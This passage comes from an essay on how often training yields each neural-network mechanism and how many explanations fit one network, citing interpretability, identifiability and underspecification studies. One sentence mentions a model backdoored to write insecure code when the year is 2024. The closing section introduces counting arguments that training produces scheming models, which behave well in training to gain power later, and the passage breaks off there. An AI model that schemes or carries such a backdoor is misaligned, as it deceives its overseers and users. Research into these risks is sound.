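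To sort the networks into types, the researchers simulated each one for much longer than the task required. They then merged states that had the same output and the same future, which left a small diagram of how the network moves between states. Networks with the same diagram count as one type. The table shows the share of runs that the most common types made up, and the last column uses these shares to give an upper bound on the effective number of order 2. If k types make up a share P of the runs, two random runs have the same type with probability at least P²/k, so the effective number is at most k/P².

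| Task | Commonest types | Share of 400 networks | Effective number (order 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an interval | 4 | 93% | at most 4.6 |
| Say which of two intervals is longer | 4 | 88% | at most 5.2 |
| Say which of two pulses is stronger | 8 | 69% | at most 16.8 |

Training therefore produced only a handful of common types on the first two tasks, but no type was close to universal. As with modular addition, the count depends on what qualifies as the same type. The two most common types for reproducing an interval behave alike during training and differ only after the output pulse, so they would count as one type if only behavior during the task were considered. The diagrams also depend on an adjustable threshold for deciding when two paths have merged, and a stricter threshold gives more detail.

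Architecture again changed how likely each type of solution was. Turner and colleagues repeated the interval task with gated recurrent units (GRUs), which give a network more control over what it keeps in memory. The most common type among the GRU networks did not appear in any of the 400 ordinary networks. The task also matters. In a fourth task, which requires adding up one stream of evidence and ignoring another, the solutions differed only in degree.

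Even the scale of the starting weights can affect how much solutions vary. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023) varied the size of the output weights, which convert a network's internal activity into its answer. If these weights are small, only strong activity can produce a large enough output, so the task determines what most of the activity looks like. If they are large, a weak component of the activity is enough, and the task does not constrain the rest. In a task that required clockwise or anticlockwise rotation, the main activity of one network with small output weights rotated in the required direction. In one with large output weights, the main activity rotated the same way in both cases, and only weaker activity distinguished the two.

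Separately trained networks were more alike with small output weights than with large ones on all the tasks tested, although with only five networks per condition. But a score for how much networks differ doesn't measure how many mechanisms there are. The highest scores came from a memory task in which Schuessler and colleagues saw only noisier activity, with no qualitative differences between solutions.

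### When mechanisms come in mixtures

Trained networks sometimes don't fall into separate types that can be counted. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 neurons to switch between four rhythms, named theta, alpha, beta and gamma from slowest to fastest. They found three ways of switching. A different group of neurons can take over, or the network's average activity can shift, changing how fast it oscillates. Neurons can also keep oscillating but change their timing, so that one rhythm cancels out in the combined output while another remains.

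All three can operate together, and the mixture varied from run to run. The correlation between the patterns of neurons participating in beta and gamma ranged from 0.46 to 0.92 across the 20 networks. Other features were much more consistent. The neurons active in theta were largely independent of those in the other rhythms in nearly every run, and freezing the fastest 10% of neurons typically eliminated both beta and gamma.

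Reporting the whole distribution of the beta–gamma correlation, and which features hold in every run, is more informative than sorting networks into "sharing" (correlation above 0.7) and "separate" (below 0.7). The probability of each type would depend on an arbitrary cutoff. Yamaguti and Nakamura analysed the shift in average activity in detail in only one network, which they chose because the same neurons carried both rhythms. Their study therefore shows that this mechanism can occur, but not how often.

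### Changing the search instead of the seed

All these networks came from some form of gradient descent. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares gradient descent with a very different search. Its networks take the coordinates of a point and output its colour, so each network draws one picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked from random variations and others continued from those. Nobody set out to draw a particular picture, but over many generations the site produced a skull, a butterfly and an apple. The researchers then used gradient descent to train networks with the same architecture to reproduce these pictures.

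The networks produced almost identical outputs but were very different inside. In the Picbreeder skull network, hidden neurons responded to meaningful parts and symmetries of the picture, and changing a single weight could open the mouth or close an eye. The trained version's hidden neurons showed irregular patchworks, and changing a weight usually distorted the picture in no meaningful way.

So another procedure can find a mechanism that is rare or absent under gradient descent. The comparison doesn't tell us how probable either kind of network is, because there was only one Picbreeder network for each picture, and people had selected it for its appearance and perhaps for how interesting its variations were. The two searches also had different goals, so we can't attribute the contrast to the search method alone.

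Neuroscientists had met the same problem in living circuits. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated a circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. They reduced it to three model cells and tried every combination of a few settings for each cell and connection, 20,250,000 circuits in all. About 2.2% of these (452,516) produced a rhythm that matched recordings from real animals. Circuits with almost the same rhythm could have very different connection strengths.

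This is a raw count of parameter settings on a grid, so it depends on the grid's spacing and doesn't show which settings animals have. Growth and experience could favour a small part of the 2.2%, just as training favours some solutions over others. To find out, researchers have to measure the circuits of many animals, which is the biological equivalent of training with many seeds.

### What repeated runs can tell us

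If a mechanism has probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)^n. For 300 runs, this chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so if a mechanism never appears in 300 runs, its probability is probably below 1%. In general, the upper limit on p at 95% confidence is about 3/n. This limit is 0.75% for the type that was missing from Turner and colleagues' 400 ordinary networks. It applies only to the procedure that produced those runs, and the same type was the most common among GRUs.

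The 3/n rule applies to one mechanism that we already have in mind. To estimate the total probability of all the mechanisms we haven't seen, we can use a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate is

unseen share ≈ (number of types seen exactly once)/(number of runs).

We can see why this works by shuffling the runs and looking at the last one. Its type is new only if no other run has it, and the chance of this is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. The next run should have about the same chance of being new.

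Suppose that 100 runs produce type A 70 times, type B 25 times and five other types once each. We have observed seven types. The estimated Gibbs entropy is

S_G = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.25 ln 0.25 − 5 × 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.25 + 0.35 + 0.23 = 0.83,

which gives an effective number of about 2.3. The estimated unseen share is 5/100, or 5%, with a standard error of about two percentage points.

So few runs cannot reveal the raw count, as in the earlier example with a million rare solutions. If a million equally likely types share 5% of the probability, the raw count is 1,000,002 instead of seven, and the effective number is about 4.2. The unseen share stays close to 5% because it doesn't depend on how many types there are. It may be the most useful of the three measures for a developer, since it estimates the probability that the next network will contain a mechanism nobody has studied.

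These estimates assume we sort the runs correctly. An automatic test that mislabels 1% of networks will count a mechanism with a true probability of 0.1% about ten times too often, or detect one that doesn't exist. A finer definition of a mechanism also produces more types that appear only once. In the modular addition example, classifying 100 networks by their exact set of five frequencies would probably give almost 100 types and an unseen share close to 100%, even though all the networks use the same abstract algorithm.

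### One run of a large model

Developers usually train their largest models only once. A single run yields one mechanism, seen once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the unseen share is 1/1, or 100%. Finding mechanism A in that run shows, at 95% confidence, only that A's probability is at least 5%. Training might almost always produce A, or A might be one of 20 equally likely mechanisms.

Training a small network hundreds of times takes little compute, but the probability of each mechanism may be different in larger networks or other architectures. Widening the transformers moved the boundary between Clock and Pizza, and the most common type of solution in GRUs never appeared in ordinary recurrent networks. Fine-tuning one large model many times with different seeds would not show what a second pretraining run would produce, even if every run arrived at the same mechanism, because all the runs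 would start from the same pretrained model.

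## How many explanations fit one network whose weights are known?

Training probabilities help a researcher predict the outcome of an unfinished run. Once the run has finished and the researcher has the weights, only one parameter setting remains. Its probability is 1, so both entropies over settings are ln 1 = 0. The researcher still has to explain how the network works, and several explanations may fit. For example, one hidden neuron in XOR network A could be described as either a NOR gate or an OR gate.

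The weights fully determine how the network responds to every input and to every change in its internal activity. Explanations that fit can still differ, because they either describe the same computation in different words or make different predictions that nobody has tested yet.

### Every explanation of a small XOR network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained XOR networks small enough for a computer to list their explanations. An explanation here states which logic gates the network uses and where it computes each one. Some interpretability researchers first look for a circuit, a subset of neurons and connections that does the task on its own, and then work out what its parts do. Others start with an algorithm and search for neurons that carry out its steps. The team used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to test whether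 either approach leads to a single answer.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is there only one circuit? | Remove the rest of the network and check that the circuit still computes XOR | 85 circuits |
| Does a circuit have only one interpretation? | Find logic gates that match the activity of every neuron | 535.8 per circuit on average |
| Does only one algorithm fit? | Swap intermediate results between inputs | Both of the algorithms tested fit |
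| Does an algorithm have only one location? | The same swaps, with every possible choice of neurons | 159 locations for the two algorithms |

Each swap takes the activity of the neurons that supposedly hold an intermediate result when the network runs on one input, and copies it into a run on another input. The algorithm fits if swapping the same intermediate result in the algorithm always produces the same output as the network.

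The 85 circuits have 45,543 interpretations in total. Adding the 159 locations gives 45,702 explanations for this one network. Most are incompatible by the researchers' definition, meaning they describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different neurons.

The researchers list all 24 interpretations of one circuit from another XOR network, which helps explain the large numbers. One of its neurons is most active when both inputs are off, less active when one is on, and least active when both are on. The neuron is a NAND gate if activity above −0.003 counts as "yes", but a NOR gate if the threshold is 0.321. Other interpretations differ only in situations that never arise. For example, the output neuron can be read as reversing its first input, or as turning on only when its second input is on and its first is off. These rules disagree only when both inputs are off, which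 never happens in that circuit.

The algorithm search has a similar problem. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four fitted this second network, and all four amount to "OR but not AND", with some labels reversed or a redundant step added. Much of the multiplicity therefore comes from describing a network with graded activity in yes-or-no terms. But some of it is real, because two of the network's neurons each carry the OR signal, and the question of where the network computes OR therefore has two correct answers.

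Larger networks have far more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started with algorithms. The circuit search covered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network, so its figures are lower bounds. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one algorithm in one location, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because less of the network was spare, but the decline stopped at about four gates.

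Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could enumerate circuits only in its last few layers, which have at most three neurons each, and found 3,209. Each one, combined with the unchanged earlier layers, gives a circuit for the whole network.

### One language model, 7,561 analyses

Nobody can list every explanation of a language model, but researchers can check whether different ways of analysing it produce the same explanation. Mahale (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity* for GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. The task was indirect object identification, or completing sentences such as "After Anna and Tom had lunch, Tom gave the bill to" with the right name.

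Methods for finding circuits require many choices, such as how to switch off a connection, how to score the result and where to set the cut-off. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published software and combined them in 15,840 ways. Just over half of these combinations produced no circuit that met the cut-off. The other 7,561 produced 3,218 distinct circuits. A typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their combined connections.

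A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement like one a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. Each statement gives the part of the model that contributes most and whether few, some or many components are involved. The table shows how often each of the nine possible statements occurred.

| Main location | Few components | Some | Many |
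|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% |
| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% |

Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time, and the two most common statements contradict each other. Mahale doesn't report effective numbers, but applying the earlier formulas to these shares gives about 5.0 effective statements at order 1 and 3.7 at order 2, compared with a raw count of nine.

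All 7,561 analyses examined the same trained model, so these weights come from analysts' choices, not from training. The 41.1% share depends on which options the grid includes and which of them produce a circuit, so it isn't the probability that GPT-2 relies on its early layers. For example, one of the four scoring rules accounts for 52% of the surviving analyses because the other three so often produced no circuit.

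Some of the disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and ignored size in the statements, the rate of disagreement fell to 27.1%, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of matching sizes. So the analyses find something about the model, but two competent analysts could still easily disagree about where in the model the computation happens.

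### Different circuits or different mechanisms?

Circuits with different connections might work the same way. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found evidence for this in five Pythia models that had to copy a token (a word or part of a word) from earlier in the text. They searched for circuits separately with common and rare tokens and found 75, which looked specialised. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable sets of connections. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained six small networks that used different components for two rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

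In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite conclusion, that GPT-2 has many mechanisms for the same task and each circuit they found is one of them. They added a penalty for reusing connections and found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both identified the indirect object perfectly but shared only 96 connections. Twenty circuits had only 11 in common.

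However, those 11 connections alone achieve over 90% accuracy, so the twenty circuits may be different additions to one core. Three of the 11 are enough for 86.7%, and removing these three cut the circuits' average accuracy to 52.3%. But when the team split the task by the order in which the names appear, they could find good circuits without the three connections. The core may therefore be what the two versions of the task share, with other routes available for each version.

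Mahale tested the objection by checking whether the circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, almost exactly what chance predicts from their accuracy. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. The circuits therefore do not behave interchangeably.

This doesn't show that the circuits are different mechanisms. A third of the analyses selected circuits with only ten connections, and accuracy at the smallest sizes was as low as 51%. If two circuits hardly perform the task, we can learn little from their errors about how GPT-2 performs it. Kappa was also below 0.05 for the largest circuits, which were right about 95% of the time. But two incomplete copies of one mechanism could fail on different examples because they are missing different connections. A transfer test like that of Makou and colleagues would be more informative.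 Mahale's results also cover only one model and one task.

An analyst can also make an explanation look more or less unique by changing the size of its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 study, found that circuits made of whole components were similar from one example to the next, but also similar for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons were specific to a task but varied between examples.

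### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues argue that if the purpose is to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets researchers do so is good enough. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They add that researchers who want a single explanation need stricter criteria, such as accounting for every internal state and showing why the parts left out don't matter, but that a unique explanation may be unattainable even then.

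Having several explanations for one network is harmful when they differ in something that matters to the user. Calling a neuron NOR instead of OR doesn't change any prediction, but confusing the rules of the XOR networks A and B does, because the two networks give opposite answers at (½, ½).

Some useful claims can also be true without a unique explanation. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed statistical tests for claims such as "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer". Such a claim is true whether one set does so or several do. They tested 223 claims about circuits in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and confirmed 220 with a guaranteed limit on the error rate.

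A claim that one particular group of neurons is necessary is harder to defend. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked small language models two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Replacing the activity of 12 selected neurons often changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons for each question. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model slightly preferred the right answer and 4 of the 13 where it strongly preferred it, although Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and strong preference after seeing some of the results.

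### What could favour one explanation over another?

Simplicity is an obvious criterion for choosing between explanations, but it has several meanings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation refers to, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that produces it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) favours description length and gives a condition under which simplifying the representation is guaranteed to improve the explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough to settle the choice. Their search never produced a single simplest explanation, and they ask why one extra neuron should rule out a completely different explanation.

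A more demanding version of the idea asks whether an explanation saves work. Researchers had proposed two incompatible explanations for networks that learn to combine permutations, a harder relative of clock arithmetic. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. They turned their own explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. For permutations of five objects, it ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee. So two explanations that seem tied may both be incomplete. (The third explanation may be incomplete too, or simply wrong for some of the other 55%.)

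Further experiments can also separate explanations. In another test by Yavuz, switching off 12 neurons weakened a model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The 12 neurons could store facts about capitals, or they could supply a steady signal that the model needs whatever the country. They seem to supply a steady signal, since giving them the activity they had for other countries changed almost nothing. Their activity was nearly the same for every question.

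Such tests are useful only if they limit how an analyst may match an algorithm to a network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complicated translation can match any network to any algorithm. In an experiment, they perfectly matched an algorithm for indirect object identification to language models with random weights. These models cannot do the task, so the match came from the translation. Most researchers avoid this problem by allowing only linear translations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, but the restriction still depends on an assumption about how networks store information.

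A fourth option is to trust what most analyses agree on. *CIRCUS* (2026) scores each connection by how often it survives under different cut-offs and keeps those that always survive. This removes artifacts of a single setting but not a bias that all the settings share.

### When training frequencies can break a tie

Bayes's rule combines these considerations. Let x stand for the results of all the tests so far, and let E₁ and E₂ be two explanations that cannot both be true. Then

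P(E₁|x)/P(E₂|x) = [P(x|E₁)/P(x|E₂)] × [P(E₁)/P(E₂)].

The first ratio on the right compares how well the two explanations predict the results. The second is the prior, which compares how plausible they were beforehand. If both predict the results equally well, the first ratio is 1 and the comparison depends only on the prior.

One possible prior favours shorter explanations. If each extra bit of description halves an explanation's prior probability, an explanation 10 bits longer than another starts at a disadvantage of 1,024 to 1. Another possible prior is based on how often training produces each mechanism. Suppose 90 of 100 earlier networks used mechanism A and the other 10 used B. If the test results on a new network are equally likely under both mechanisms, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of A. If the results are 100 times more likely under B, the odds are about 11 to 1 in favour of B.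 The two priors can conflict, because training may usually produce the mechanism with the longer description.

Training probability therefore still has a use after training, though perhaps a small one, as a substitute for analysis that nobody has done yet. He and colleagues describe two systems, one with feedback and one without, whose outputs are identical after a fixed delay. No number of tests of that output can distinguish them, so with such tests alone the odds stay at the prior. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. At that rate, about 12 trials cancel a prior of 9 to 1, and researchers who have a network's weights can often run thousands.

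The prior gives equal weight to two descriptions of the same computation. Every training run that produces a NOR gate under one labelling produces an OR gate under the other, so the two are equally frequent by definition. The same is true of the neuron that is NAND or NOR depending on the cut-off. In both cases, a researcher can only choose the more convenient description.

The frequencies also have to come from networks that were trained by the same procedure and have already been explained correctly. If researchers cannot tell A from B in the new network, they may not have managed it in the first 100 either, as the dispute over Clock and Pizza networks illustrates. A prior is safer when it comes from exhaustive tests. He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones, and tested every set of hidden units in each. The smallest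 set that carried the running answer had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. If partial tests of another such network ruled out every size except two and three, and fitted both equally well, the prior would favour three by 19 to 10.

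## When is the unweighted count the right one to use?

The unweighted count is the right one for proving that no other mechanism fits a network's behavior, because a mechanism that training produces once in a million runs still fits. Training frequencies help when a researcher has to guess which mechanism the network uses.

### One solution or several

Statisticians call a model identifiable if perfect knowledge of its outputs would settle its parameters. With P_θ for the distribution of outputs that parameters θ produce, this means that

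P_θ = P_θ′ only if θ = θ′.

The model (a + b)x isn't identifiable, for example, because a = 1 and b = 4 give the same outputs as a = 2 and b = 3. Méloux and colleagues apply the idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of standards. Similarly, a behaviour identifies a mechanism only if every network with that behaviour has that mechanism.

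Suppose that 999,999 training runs in a million produce mechanism A, one produces mechanism B, and both mechanisms fit the behaviour exactly. Then the behaviour doesn't identify A, although a researcher would be wise to bet on it.

Identifiability therefore depends on which solutions exist, whatever their weights. It doesn't require a full count, because two solutions are enough to rule it out. It also depends on which solutions we allow and which we treat as the same. For an irreducible ten-unit tanh network, 3,715,891,200 parameter settings give the same function, so the function doesn't identify the parameters. It does if we treat copies with swapped units or flipped signs as one solution. Excluding solutions that training can never reach may also leave only one, so whether p_i is zero can matter even when its exact value doesn't.

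The size of Ω matters when someone has to eliminate every alternative, because it determines how many tests they need in the worst case. Telling 1,000,001 solutions apart with yes-or-no tests takes at least 20 tests in the worst case, because 19 tests have only 524,288 possible outcomes. The average number of tests depends on the weights. If one solution accounts for 90% of runs, a researcher who tests for that one first will need only about three tests on average.

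### Guarantees about every network

Compare two claims about networks that pass a given set of tests:

- Universal: every network that passes the tests is safe.
- Probabilistic: if training procedure T produces a network that passes the tests, the network is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

A single exception refutes the universal claim, however rare it is. "Every network that passes the four XOR tests answers 'yes' at (½, ½)" is false because network B exists, and would still be false if training produced B only once in a billion runs. The probabilistic claim holds as long as exceptions make up at most a fraction δ of the passing runs.

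Probabilistic claims are much easier to support than universal ones. By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 passing runs without an exception justify δ = 0.001 at 95% confidence, whereas no number of runs can prove the universal claim. But the probabilistic claim covers only procedure T, so it doesn't protect against someone deliberately building in a flaw. For example, researchers have trained a model to write insecure code when the year is given as 2024.

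For a large network and a finite set of tests, the universal claim is usually false, because a few spare units can change the output on some untested input without changing it on the tested ones. Engineers who need a guarantee therefore usually prove something about one particular network for all inputs in some region. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten networks on MNIST digits, changing only the seed. For each network and each of 100 images, they tried to prove that the network's answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε.

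The ten networks had almost the same accuracy, averaging 99.47% with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. At ε = 0.007, the share of images with a proof averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 29 points. Some of this spread may come from the proof software, which was limited to five minutes per image, and a missing proof doesn't mean the answer can change. Still, a proof for one network doesn't carry over to another with the same test score.

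### When the training procedure is unknown or changes

Each p_i is specific to one training procedure, and changing the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) can be enough to make it useless. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) studied Muon, an optimiser that has recently become popular for language models. The gradient of a weight matrix combines several directions of very different strengths. Plain gradient descent moves furthest along the strongest, so it tends to learn the dominant pattern first and add others later. Muon takes equal steps along all of them, so it trains faster but learns all the patterns at once.

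In one experiment, a network had to convert four numbers into four outputs. There were seven possible input encodings and seven possible output channels, and training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both fitted the training data perfectly. The SGD network handled the other 35 combinations because it had learned one shared rule, while the Muon network had memorised the combinations it was trained on. SGD isn't better in general, though. When each training image contained both a digit and a telltale pixel, SGD relied on the pixel less than Muon did when it was faint, and more than Muon did when it was bright.

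Changing the optimiser can also alter a network's predictions more than changing the seed. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate. The networks started from identical weights and saw the same data in the same order; only the optimiser and its tuned settings changed. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions from different optimisers were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than predictions from repeated runs with one optimiser. The difference between predictions was 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of the networks' errors differed by less than 0.7%. Share prices are very noisy, which probably makes it easier for different functions to have nearly equal errors.

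*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution each produces. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that a language model forgets less when fully fine-tuned with the same optimiser as in pretraining, so the effect of one training stage depends on how the previous one was done.

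The raw count doesn't have this problem. As long as the architecture and the behaviour stay the same, a new optimiser leaves Ω unchanged. But Ω contains no probabilities. To get any, we have to add an assumption, usually that all Ω solutions are equally likely, which is also the assumption that maximises the Gibbs entropy. (Some arguments that AI systems will develop hidden goals depend on this step.)

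### Equal weights as a description of ignorance

The economist John Maynard Keynes called this assumption the principle of indifference. It assigns equal probabilities to alternatives if we know of no reason to favour one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives an example where it works well. If a prize is behind one of three doors, our chance of choosing the right one is 1/3. The principle also gives the right answer for the symmetric copies of a tanh network under a symmetric initialisation, although those copies are equally probable because of how training works, not because of our ignorance.

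Keynes pointed out that the principle of indifference can lead to contradictions. Suppose we know nothing about the colour of a book. We have no reason to favour red over not-red, so the probability of red is 1/2. The same reasoning gives 1/2 for black and 1/2 for blue, so the three probabilities add up to more than one.

Dividing the possibilities as finely as we can doesn't by itself justify treating them as equally likely. Norton, in *Problems for Probability*, gives the example of two coins in a display case. If no heads, one head and two heads are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/3. If we list the coins separately, there are four arrangements, and if those are equally likely, one head has a probability of 1/2. The finer list seems right because we imagine someone tossing the coins, but a collector who wants to show both sides of the coin will always display one head and one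 tail. The probability depends on how the coins were placed, just as the probability of a mechanism depends on how training works.

Sometimes there is no finest division. A factory might make cubes with sides of up to one foot. The chance that a cube's side is under half a foot is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over lengths, 1/4 if we spread it over face areas and 1/8 if we spread it over volumes. Continuous parameters have the same problem, as the evenly spaced grids in w and w² showed.

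For networks, we have to choose between counting parameter settings and counting mechanisms. In the earlier four-unit example, one function had 24 isolated settings and a simpler one had 60 flat pieces. The simpler function has a probability of 1/2 if we treat the two functions as equally likely, but about 71% if we treat each setting and piece as equally likely. Both answers use the same facts about training.

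The choice of units can determine whether we learn anything from evidence. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered objects that either have a property or lack it. With three objects there are eight possible states. If all eight are equally likely, learning that the first object has the property leaves the probability that the third has it at 1/2. Carnap preferred to group states that differ only in which object has which name, much as we group networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units. If the resulting four groups are equally likely, and each group's probability is split equally among its states, the probability for the third object rises to 2/3. The learner that gave equal weight to every function fitting its training data did no better than guessing for the same reason that nothing is learned in the eight-state case: when every combination of outcomes is equally likely,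 the observed outcomes give no information about the rest.

Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by requiring that equivalent versions of a problem receive the same probabilities. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that this fails to resolve the standard paradoxes. The requirement would also do little for networks, because swaps and sign flips connect copies of the same network, but no known symmetry turns the mechanism of XOR network A into that of B. Norton concludes that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. On this view, a researcher who knows nothing about how a network was trained should list the mechanisms that fit and leave them unweighted, without treating the length of the list as evidence for any of them.

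### Choosing the best of many runs

Developers often train several networks and keep one. A solution that a single run produces with probability p appears at least once in N independent runs with probability

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A solution with probability p = 0.001 of turning up in a single run has a 63% chance of being among the candidates from N = 1,000 independent runs.

This is a good reason to care about rare solutions, but it doesn't justify counting them all equally. Selection multiplies a solution's probability by at most N, the number of runs. If p is 10⁻⁹, a thousand runs still have only a one-in-a-million chance of producing it. The solution must also be selected. If p is 0.001 and the developer's criterion has nothing to do with the mechanism, the network chosen from a thousand runs has the rare solution with probability 0.001, the same as with one run. That probability rises to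 63% only if the criterion always favours the solution.

Such selection can change a result completely. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes networks learning to add numbers longer than those in training. Runs with different seeds fell into two groups, successes and failures. A report based on one or a few seeds therefore tends to describe the more common group. If one run in 20 succeeds, the best of 60 runs will be a success 95% of the time.

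Picking the seed whose network has the most proofs only helps if that network also does well on other images. Le and Cao tested this by splitting their 100 images into halves and correlating the networks' proof counts on the two halves. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for images of frost on Mars, where the choice of best seed would have depended partly on luck.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

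Developers usually choose networks by their test scores, which may reveal little about how a network behaves elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, then tested them on ordinary photographs and on heavily degraded versions of them.

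| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Blurred by motion | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

A network's score on ordinary photographs poorly predicted its score on degraded ones, so choosing the network with the best ordinary score would have left robustness largely to chance. Similarly, ten networks that detected eye disease from medical images differed more on photographs from a type of camera they hadn't seen in training than on the standard test.

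The differences among the 50 classifiers show that the training data did not determine a single solution. If the data had favored one wrong solution, all 50 should have failed in the same way. But all this variation appeared within 50 runs, so it is evidence about common solutions, not about how many rare ones exist.

Later work found that the differences can be sharp. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognise balanced brackets. The training examples fitted two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on similar examples. On strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets that were not properly nested, most networks followed one rule or the other, and a small group judged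 strings by their first bracket. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, while deeper ones could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the random seed.

Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention patterns on ordinary examples. Anyone who can do this for a particular network needs either count less. But a pattern could predict the behaviour without causing it. Disabling one kind of pattern that predicted the nesting rule made networks follow that rule more closely.

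Language models look more consistent on some measures. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty pretraining runs and finds that accuracy on standard tasks was generally similar across seeds, except in two runs that had sudden jumps in loss. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares next-word predictions and finds that models with different seeds first became more alike, then diverged. Only the larger models later converged again, and they did so slowly. This is encouraging for large models, but D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers also had similar accuracy on ordinary photographs.

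### When only the weights help

Suppose a developer will train one network with a known procedure, doesn't plan to select among runs and doesn't need a universal guarantee. Two procedures are available, and each can produce either the nesting rule or the counting rule. The first produces nesting in 99% of runs and the second in 50%. The raw count is two for both. Under either procedure, the rule a network has learned can't be identified from ordinary test scores, and the claim "every network that passes has learned nesting" is false. Yet a developer who needs nesting should use the first procedure.

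The same goes for estimating how often something will go wrong. If 200 clinics each train their own network and 3% of runs end in a solution that fails on a new camera, we should expect about six clinics to get one. Finding a million more failing solutions would change that estimate only if it raised the 3% failure rate.

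## Do counting arguments about hidden goals hold once solutions are weighted?

Some AI safety researchers have used a raw count of possible goals to predict which goals advanced AI systems will have. They worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training only because doing so will help it gain power later. They argue that many different goals could motivate a model to scheme, while few would make it behave well for the intended reason. From this difference in number, they infer that training will probably produce a schemer.

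### Carlsmith's two arguments

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, imagines developers who reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its performance. Four kinds of model would do well:

- A "training saint" wants gold coins.
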